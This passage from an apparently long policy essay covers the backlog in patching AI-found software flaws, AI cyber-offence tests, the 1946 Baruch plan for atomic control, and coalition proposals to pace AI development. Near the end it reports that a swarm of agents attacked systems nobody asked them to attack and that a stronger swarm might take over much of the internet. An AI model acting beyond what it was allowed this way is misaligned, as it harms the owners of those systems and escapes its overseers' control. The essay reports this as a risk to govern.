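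| Step | Flaws | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude model flags a possible flaw | 37,966 | Very little time needed |
| An outside security firm reviews it | 6,376 | Experts reproduce each flaw and judge how serious it is |
| The maintainers receive a report | 5,087 | Somebody checks for existing fixes and writes the report |
| The maintainers respond | 3,635 | Many maintainers are volunteers with a pile of other reports |
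| The maintainers release a patch | 629 | They design and test a repair |
| Users install the patch | Unknown | Someone has to update every affected device |

The first long delay is the review. The security firms had looked at only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic had yet to report many of the flaws they had confirmed because it lacked the capacity. It sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review, leaving the maintainers to check them.

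Reports of supposed flaws can waste software maintainers' time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looks at 34 published reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor ones, but had not yet judged the other nine. The outside firms, by contrast, confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed.

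The second long delay is the wait for a patch. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, so the repair is fairly quick once somebody gets to it. But 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch in November. Even at 100 patches a month, which is faster than the average since April, clearing them would take almost four years. Some of these reports will turn out to be false alarms, which shortens the queue, but new reports keep arriving. Anthropic says 629 flaws have been patched, but Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Only 15 of those were made since September, and over the same two months Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew by almost 12,000.

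Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Users of Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is more than three times the open-source total after seven months, mainly because a company does not have to wait for a volunteer in another organisation.

A simple sum shows why queues matter so much. Say that checking and reporting a flaw takes *c* months, patching it takes *p*, installing the patch takes *u*, and defenders start *h* months before attackers have an equally good tool. Users are then exposed for

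*c* + *p* + *u* − *h* months,

or not at all if the result is negative. Suppose, for illustration, that checking takes one month, patching half a month and installation three months. With a six-month head start, users are safe with six weeks to spare. If the flaw first waits four months in a queue, the same users are exposed for two and a half months. Finding the flaw faster does nothing for them after that.

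Disclosure rules make it harder to time defences. Researchers usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. This works less well when several groups have similar AI tools, because if other honest researchers can rediscover the flaw, attackers can too. Garrity had warned that others would find flaws during the wait, and he reports that Anthropic's ledger marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two in September.

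So far few attackers seem to have done so. Of the 442 publicly recorded flaws that Garrity credits to Anthropic, he knows of only two that anyone has used in a real attack. He takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger, but the low count is also consistent with early access having worked, since defenders patched many of these flaws before the details came out.

### The pressure to hurry

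In April, Mythos Preview beat the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended network. By December, two models from another company, OpenAI, could do far more. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

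The test favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no security team was watching. The result is strong evidence that good security settings alone will not stop these models. It is much weaker evidence about networks with alert defenders, who might notice an intruder within five hours and cut off the connection. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

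Defenders could install patches faster, but a rushed patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. But the director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Some of the delay before a patch is installed is therefore useful, because administrators spend it testing the patch.

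AI can write patches as well as find flaws, and many of Anthropic's partners use Mythos for both. Somebody still has to check the patches. The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches can introduce new weaknesses, and quotes a figure of roughly 44% for how often AI coding tasks in general did so.

### Why biology is slower

Biological defences take much longer to reach people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites a study finding that biology favours offence. The history of the Covid-19 vaccines suggests some of the reasons. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing took most of the year, and regulators authorised the first well-tested vaccines in December. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received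 a dose.

A software company can copy a patch for free and send it to a billion devices overnight. A vaccine has to be tested in volunteers, made in factories and injected into each person, while the virus copies itself. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, aims to have new vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. That would be much faster than in 2020, but a fast-spreading virus could still reach every continent in that time.

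Software developers can also remove a flaw for good and scan new code before they release it, whereas doctors can't rewrite the human body to remove its weaknesses. Anthropic hopes that these abilities will eventually give software defenders a permanent lead. The closest equivalent in biology is protection against many germs at once, such as filtered air and good masks, which people could put in place before they know what the next pathogen is.

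### Tools that serve both sides

Anthropic blocks most security work on its public models to keep attackers from using them, and gives vetted professionals more freedom in three tiers, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains. The Hacker News gives the results of a test with 50 attack-related tasks on the model Claude Opus 5.5:

| Access | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|
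| General public | All 50 |
| First tier, for defensive work | 46 |
| Second tier, which adds authorised test attacks | None |

In the second tier, the model completed 34 of the tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. Vetting is the only protection in this tier, and a stolen account or a dishonest employee would get past it. A looser rule would help attackers, but a stricter one would stop security teams from testing their own networks the way an attacker would. The third tier has even fewer safeguards and is open only to a limited set of organisations.

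Biologists have a similar problem, because testing a vaccine against a modified virus may require someone to make that virus first. Drexler proposed building defences that cannot be used to attack. He imagined a missile shield in space that would fire automatically, and only at a massive launch from any side, so that no general could aim it. A software patch comes fairly close to this, since nobody can use it to break into a computer that has installed it. But an attacker can compare the program before and after the patch to find the flaw, then attack everyone who has not updated.

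### Who pays for protection?

Private companies have little reason to develop protection against a disaster that may never happen. Hughes argues that antivirus software is an exception, and that nobody can expect a private market for defences against nanotechnology or even for pandemic vaccines. His main example is Project BioShield, a multibillion-dollar programme that the US government began in 2004 to buy vaccines and treatments against biological weapons. Big drug companies stayed away because almost the only customers would be governments buying for stockpiles. In 2006 the government cancelled the programme's largest contract, worth $877 million, after a small company called VaxGen fell behind on a new anthrax vaccine.

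The United States then created an agency, BARDA, that pays developers in stages as they reach research goals, so they do not have to wait for a final sale. Hughes wrote before anyone could judge the results. In 2020 BARDA helped pay for Moderna's vaccine, which suggests public money can solve much of the problem, at least once a threat has arrived and the budget is large.

Open-source software has the same shortage of paying customers, because anyone can use it for free. When it launched its programme, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. The credits made it cheaper to find flaws, but the longest waits were for people to check and repair them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces another $35 million for open-source security, including patching,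 but this too is in credits. Hughes would tax the companies that profit from risky technologies and spend the money on protection. Unlike credits, that money could pay maintainers' salaries.

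## Would a world federation solve the problem?

A government can restrict dangerous work and pay for defences only within its own borders. States usually deal with dangers from abroad by making treaties. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and each of them has to turn it into national law, police its own people and choose to remain in it. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

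A world federation would depend less on each state's goodwill. Its laws would apply directly to people and companies, so a scientist who built a forbidden weapon could be tried in a federal court even if their own government had ordered the work. The federation could own the most dangerous facilities, license the others, and enforce its rules in a country whose government objected. The European Union has some of these powers, since its regulations bind companies directly and the European Commission can fine them. But the Union has no army, and any member can leave, as Britain did in 2020.

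The closest thing to a global test came in 1946, when the United States proposed giving an international body such powers over one technology, atomic energy.

### The plan to own the world's uranium

Vannevar Bush and James Conant ran American weapons research during the Second World War. In September 1944 they thought the American and British lead on the atomic bomb would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. After that, they believed, only international agreements could protect anyone from secret research and surprise attacks.

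In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, a government committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, for advice. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped most of their work. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) presented their proposals and is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

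The consultants first tried to design a system in which states promised not to make bombs and inspectors checked that they kept the promise, but gave it up. Power stations and bombs need the same materials and many of the same plants, so inspectors would have to work out the purpose of legal activities. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they were inspecting. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

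They proposed an Atomic Development Authority instead. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries and plants that make bomb material. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, but states and companies could operate research reactors and, in time, power stations under licence. Inspection would become much easier, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what the owner meant to do with the ore. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country for access.

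The Authority would have no army strong enough to defend its plants against the country they were in. The consultants wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its territory, its rivals would still have theirs and the seizure would warn everyone else.

All of this relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so that control of one ore gives control of the bomb. Barnard and colleagues admitted that the problem would be "vastly more difficult" if bombs could be made from clay or iron. Biology is closer to clay, because the materials and machines for engineering a virus are in ordinary laboratories all over the world. AI is somewhere in between. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips from a few manufacturers, but better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed.

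### Baruch adds punishment and removes the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan to the new UN commission. Baruch kept the Authority and its monopoly. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he added penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using a bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material fit for a bomb
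- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed
- interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence

Courts could punish individuals as well as states, on the principles that the Allies had just applied to Nazi leaders at Nuremberg.

Each of the five great powers can veto any punishment in the UN Security Council. Baruch's most disputed demand was that a state that broke its promise not to build atomic weapons should have no veto. He argued there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. According to Time's *international faces to the sun*, delegates applauded the speech and then privately called the veto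 clause "unrealistic".

They had a point, because Baruch did not say whose forces would carry out the punishment. The great powers might have acted together against a small country, but punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant a world war. Those two countries would therefore have kept a veto in practice, even though Baruch's clause would have abolished the legal one.

### Control first or disarmament first?

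Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons. According to a US government summary posted online by the human rights group ICAAD, the treaty gave states three months after ratification to destroy their stocks, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. When critics complained that his treaty would leave each country to punish its own offenders, Gromyko replied that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. At the end of July, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he also thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

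| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority | Each state |
| What happens to violators | Other states get a warning and decide | Fixed penalties, with no veto | National courts; Security Council sanctions, subject to veto |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Date left open | Once the controls work | Within three months of ratification |

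The last row was the hardest to settle. Under the American order of events, the Soviet Union would have let foreign geologists survey its territory and handed over its mines while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, the Americans would have known where the Soviet uranium was and would have lost nothing. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

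The Americans openly wanted the safer side of this bargain. The consultants had required that a country such as the United States still be relatively secure if the plan failed. Acheson's committee worried that even the first, limited release of information might save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme. Even a simultaneous exchange would have favoured the United States, because it would have kept its knowledge and could have rebuilt its bombs faster than any other country could build its first.

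On 30 December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that Gromyko again objected to losing the veto and said that the plan violated the UN Charter. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and the plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to *international control*, a US Energy Department history published by OSTI. Later that year the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections but still wanted each state to own its plants. By 1948 the Americans themselves wanted to suspend the commission's work. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test, which roughly fits Bush and Conant's estimate.

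### Could the two sides have agreed?

A world federation would probably not solve the problem on either side's terms. According to OSTI, both governments had a reason to refuse. The United States was sending its troops home from Europe and saw the bomb as its protection against the Soviet army, and the Soviet Union would not surrender its veto. The historian Barton Bernstein similarly concluded in the 1970s that neither government would take the risks the other required.

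Papers from Stalin's archive have since shown that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely. But the two men "did not necessarily believe that an agreement was even possible or desirable", according to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and it continued throughout the negotiations. Truman was no more flexible. He would not agree to give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not make its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

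Baruch's veto clause gave Gromyko an easy reason to object, and a plan without it might have kept the talks going longer. But even that plan would have let foreigners own Soviet mines and search Soviet territory for ore, which Stalin's government was very unlikely to accept. Conditions in 1946 were better than they are likely to be again. Only one country had the weapon, building it depended on one ore, the negotiators had just been allies, and everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima.

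### Einstein, Russell and Bostrom

Albert Einstein wanted to go further than Baruch. In *The Atlantic Monthly* of November 1945, he argued that the United States should give the secret of the bomb to a world government and to nobody else. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would found this government and hand over all their military power to it. To ease Soviet suspicion, he suggested that the Soviet Union write the first draft of its constitution. He feared that a world government might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more.

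Bertrand Russell wanted a world government for reasons that went beyond the bomb. He expected science to bring "vast upheavals and appalling suffering" unless the world met four conditions. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) lists them as a single world government with a monopoly of military force, enough economic equality to remove envy, low birth rates everywhere, and room for individual initiative. Russell thought the government had to come first because the other conditions would depend on it. While only the United States had the bomb, he was willing to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. Einstein shared Russell's goal, but Russell's method could have started the war both men wanted to prevent.

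Bostrom's argument is more limited. It concerns what the world must be able to do, not any particular constitution. If a new weapon gave an advantage to whoever struck first, an effective global authority could order all states to dismantle it and inspect those states as closely as necessary. It could also keep its own arsenal in case anyone cheated.

Bostrom thinks it would be risky to wait for the danger to appear before building a global authority. Negotiations can take decades, and a new technology may leave much less time. The Cold War superpowers managed only limited disarmament, even though both accepted that nuclear war could destroy them and, by his estimate, getting rid of most of the weapons would have saved over ten trillion dollars. The authority he proposes would need power only over disasters on the scale of civilisation. It would not have to be a federation, since one dominant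 superpower could in theory do the same job.

Bostrom says explicitly that he gives no verdict on global governance, though critics often read him as recommending it. He treats protection against a vulnerable world as one reason for it, and the strength of that reason depends on how probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is. Against it, he lists the loss of useful competition between states, a remote bureaucracy and a "single point of failure", since a bad ideology that captured a world government might never have to compete with a better one.

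Sundaram thinks the tradition from Russell to Bostrom relies too much on control from above and neglects what scientists, funders and professional bodies can do themselves. Her main historical example, the Asilomar conference on DNA, also shows a limit of self-regulation, because the scientists left biological warfare off the agenda.

### A federation by 2150

In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess (2022) accepts that nobody can create a world government soon. He wants to build one in small steps over more than a century, to deal with climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI. In the next 10 to 20 years he would settle for new treaties on biological weapons and AI, national offices to oversee biotechnology, a larger Security Council and a narrower veto. Later generations would add weighted voting, so that UN decisions reflect economic and military power, and a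 collective force that could deal with "rogues, cheaters, or fanatics". He chose 2150 as a rough date for the finished federation.

National governments would still do most of the governing. The federation would handle only matters that no country can manage alone, such as military security, climate change and dangerous technologies. This is the principle of subsidiarity, which leaves each task to the lowest level of government that can do it. As further safeguards, Bess would separate the legislature, executive and courts, have several people share the top executive office, and require a large majority in the world legislature for major action.

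He also wants the UN to run a guaranteed minimum income for everyone on Earth. That would require enormous taxes and is hard to fit into a short list of federal matters.

Bess's best evidence that gradual change can work is Western Europe. In 1950 its countries were recovering from the latest of many wars, and about four decades later they signed the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. But the signatories were all democracies, and most of them were allies under American protection. Bess's federation would have to include dictatorships and rivals with nuclear missiles aimed at one another.

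The timetable is a bigger difficulty. At the illustrative 1% yearly risk used earlier, the chance of a catastrophe between now and 2150 would be about 71%. Bess would answer that cooperation helps gradually, so the yearly risk should fall long before the federation is complete. That may work for climate change, but it looks much less promising for AI, where Bess expected the worst effect of the next decade or two to be lost jobs. By 2026, four years after the book came out, AI models could already break into company networks in tests.

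### Could the federation itself become the danger?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a world government strong enough to do what Bostrom describes would probably raise the risk of catastrophe overall. Many of the deadliest events in history were famines and massacres that governments inflicted on their own people. A world government would have to stay in power for centuries to do its job, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, blame minorities for its failures and suppress any invention that might create a rival. It would probably want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, and every ambitious faction in the world would try to capture it.

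Tabarrok also doubts that such a government would use its power well even if it stayed honest. Existing states could already end harmful subsidies for fossil fuels and farming, but mostly they do not, because the people who receive the money care more than the people who pay. A world government could spread the cost of a bad policy over billions of people, so each of them would have even less reason to object.

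A world government could also make honest mistakes. In 1948 the Soviet Union suppressed genetics as a false science. Biologists elsewhere continued to study it, and Soviet scientists could eventually use their work to catch up. If a world government had made the same decision, nobody could legally have continued the research. Tabarrok worries that a world government would stop research on a defence in the same way.

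Bess's safeguards partly address this. A faction would have to capture several institutions and leaders at once, and subsidiarity would leave schools, police and most of the economy outside its reach. Bess still lists a takeover by one nation or group among the ways the federation could fail, leading either to an "Orwellian superstate" or to a worldwide civil war. A short list of federal powers can also grow. The US federal government began with few powers in 1789 and now does far more than its founders intended.

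The safeguards also make major action easier to block, because a two-thirds requirement lets any bloc with more than a third of the votes stop it. With votes weighted by economic and military power, a few large countries could form such a bloc, restoring much of the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. The legislature could reduce the problem by fixing penalties in advance and leaving courts and officials to apply them without another vote. But however its institutions are arranged, a federation strong enough to make a nuclear-armed state obey could probably also oppress it.

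Some readers of Tabarrok's essay replied that he had attacked a plan that Bostrom only analyses. They also pointed out that states can govern one dangerous field strictly without a world government. Tabarrok partly agrees, accepting that treaties and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons and that moderate policing of risky technologies could help. His objection is therefore strongest against a global state that watches everybody, and weaker against a body like the Atomic Development Authority, with one field to manage and no army.

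Tabarrok would rather speed up technology in general, because he expects every dangerous invention to have an antidote. One of these readers also objected to this alternative, because an antidote protects nobody until people have it, and an attacker needs to use a weapon only once. The same reader suggested that the world might need unusually strong powers only until the danger passes. Tabarrok answers that nobody knows how to make a world government give up those powers. He is right that no one has shown how, and this matters a great deal if the powers are meant to be temporary.

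The longer the danger lasts, the more risk of tyranny is worth accepting to reduce it. Suppose a federation halves a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and permanent tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe. If a mature defence is ten years away, the federation raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from about 90% to 95%, and a 5% risk of tyranny cancels the gain. If the danger lasts a century, the chance rises from about 37% to 61%, and the federation would be worth having even with a tyranny risk of almost 40%. So the argument for a federation is weak when the interim period is short, since nobody could build one in time anyway, and much stronger for dangers that may never have a defence.

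### What the United Nations can do now

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year. Al Jazeera reported the call in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

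Even if countries agree in time, the UN will have almost none of the powers of a federation. The General Assembly can recommend rules but cannot impose them on states, let alone on companies. The Security Council can give orders, but any of its five permanent members can veto them or block a change to the Charter. Under the Charter, states were also supposed to keep troops ready for the Council's use, but they never agreed to do so. The Council came closest to making world law in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups, but the resolution still relies on each state to pass and enforce the laws.

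The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the UN's members founded in 1957, is the closest existing body to the one proposed in the 1946 plan. It inspects nuclear plants under agreements with the countries that own them, but it does not own the world's uranium. When it finds a serious violation, it reports to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

A year is long enough to write a framework. The atomic commission took 11 months from its creation to approve a plan that ten of its 12 members supported, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union did not support it. This time the United States may refuse. Four days before Guterres spoke, President Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed any robust regulation of AI.

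## What could a coalition of leading states do on its own?

A coalition of leading states can act without its rivals' consent, but it must control an input that is essential for building the dangerous technology and that outsiders cannot easily make. The members share this input with one another and refuse to sell it to anyone else, so outsiders fall behind. The members can then use part of their lead for safety, holding back their own most dangerous work while they build defences.

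Current proposals for AI ask the leading states to deny the technology to others and to hold back themselves. In the 1970s, exporters of nuclear technology agreed to restrict what they sold, but those that had nuclear weapons kept them. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year the main exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and to whom. Their rules did not stop Pakistan, whose engineer A. Q. Khan brought home centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and bought many of the parts from European firms. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998.

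### Who controls the chips?

Companies train frontier AI on advanced chips, and a few countries control the supply. American companies design most of these chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites a forecast that Huawei's chips will provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

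Chinese companies might make up for having less computing power with better methods. Anthropic argues that a lead in computing power should also produce a lead in methods, since researchers need chips for their experiments.

There are several ways around the controls. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because American law covers the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the bill had not passed the Senate by May. Chinese companies also "distil" American models by opening thousands of fake accounts, asking the models questions and training their own models on the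 answers.

China may eventually make good enough chips of its own. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years because the software for Chinese ones is unreliable and poorly documented. But it also finds that the specifications of Chinese hardware are catching up. The coalition can therefore probably count on its control of chips for a few years, though not indefinitely, and it has no comparable control in biology.

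### From coalition defence to the three-step plan

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (December 2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues urged the United States to start working with its allies at once to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. They called this approach "coalition defense" and combined it with an assessment of the threats AI might pose. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the four authors.

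In its May paper, Anthropic estimated that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 if they closed the leaks. The company argues that a close race would be bad for safety, because developers would skip tests to save time and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also thinks China is more likely to cooperate on safety if it is well behind.

The following month Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described the coalition itself. Democracies would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI and spread the economic benefits among themselves. Each would remain sovereign, and other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards. Amodei hopes membership would become so attractive that the whole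 world eventually joined.

In June he was mainly concerned with getting ahead. By September he wanted to use the lead to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents did little damage, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

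- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside experts lasting access, much like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, with help from their governments.
- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

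Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Democratic coordination is harder, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A law that limited the pace of development equally for every company would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would not need an agreement with one another.

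Such a law looks unlikely for now. President Trump opposes robust regulation, and Congress was divided in September, as Garekar reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that AI companies could regulate themselves. The United States, the coalition's most important member, therefore supports denying chips to rivals much more than it supports slowing down.

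To coordinate globally, Amodei wants to talk to China about safety while keeping the export controls. In November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". On 7 December, Betz reported that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China (*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026).

### Anthropic's interest in the plan

Anthropic would benefit from much of this. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and the May paper also asks the government to promote American AI abroad. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help the leading company stay ahead. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the leading company was Anthropic, which was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It went public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record,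 according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic's conflict of interest is a good reason to check its figures against other people's, especially on how far ahead the United States is and how much further ahead it could get. But people with no models to sell have reached similar conclusions about China. If negotiations fail, Lifland's group would also try to slow China down, while developing American AI as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

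### Is the lead long enough?

In the September essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them (Bauschard, *The Race to What?*, 2026).

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Newer estimates differ on whether the gap is shrinking or growing. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. That figure leaves out any better models that Chinese companies keep to themselves, so it may overstate the gap between the two countries. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late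 November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls and action against distillation take effect.

These averages are all shorter than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for and the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants to spend on making AI safe. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires "many years" of slowdown, and that the United States therefore probably needs an agreement with China.

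Amodei and Lifland's group disagree about how hard the research is. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He expects rapid progress now because today's models are capable enough to study. Lifland's group doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make a superintelligent AI do what people intend. Nobody has solved the problem yet, so both estimates are largely judgement.

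The size of the American lead today may also matter less than how it would change if the United States slowed down, which is the question tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. Part of China's progress comes from its own chips, data and researchers. The rest depends on the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. If American companies released better models less often, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

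A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Say that a dangerous capability is *D* months away at the current American pace, that China is *L* months behind, and that China continues at a fraction *r* of that pace. The longest delay that the coalition can afford before China gets there first is

(*D* + *L*) / *r* − *D* months.

With the capability 12 months away and a lead of seven months, the results are:

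| China's speed compared with the current American pace | Longest affordable delay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months |
| 80% | About 12 months |
| 60% | About 20 months |
| 50% | 26 months |
| 25% | 64 months |

To gain Amodei's year or two, the coalition would have to slow China by between a fifth and a half. That might be possible if China depends heavily on American chips and models, though nobody has measured the dependence well. To gain five years, it would have to slow China by almost three-quarters, which seems out of reach with export controls that already leak. The calculation also leaves out AI's growing ability to speed up research, which could help either side.

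These delays use up the whole lead, so China and the coalition would reach the dangerous capability together, in the sort of close race that Anthropic wants to avoid. To stay six months ahead, the coalition would have to subtract six months from the delay in every row, leaving only one month in the first.

### Why would outsiders comply?

A coalition can write rules for its members, but an accident or an engineered virus elsewhere could still harm them. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute, argues that a closed group cannot easily make effective rules, because inspectors have to see what happens where the risks are, including in rival states, and governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Developing countries, which often have weak health systems and poor cyber defences, appear in Amodei's June essay only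 as recipients of benefits.

Ryan points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which states designed for rivals as well as friends. He proposes four steps:

- The UN General Assembly should start a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.
- The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.
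- Experts should use the experience of arms control to design verification that works between rivals who do not trust each other.
- A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition should certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

Export controls can limit training without the target's cooperation, because a country without enough chips cannot train a frontier model. They work poorly against models that people can already download and dangers that need few chips. As an incentive, Amodei would also let outsiders who meet the coalition's standards join and buy chips. A poor country that wants data centres might well accept, but China probably would not, because members would have to give up AI-powered repression.

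Ryan's proposed body would require the strongest states to submit to it, the same difficulty that defeated the 1946 atomic plan. His other steps are more practical, and a coalition could take some of them itself, such as giving exposed countries a say in its testing standards and paying for research on verification now. A coalition can also work alongside a wider agreement, as happened with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the exporters' group began a few years later to cover its gaps.

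### Which states are democracies?

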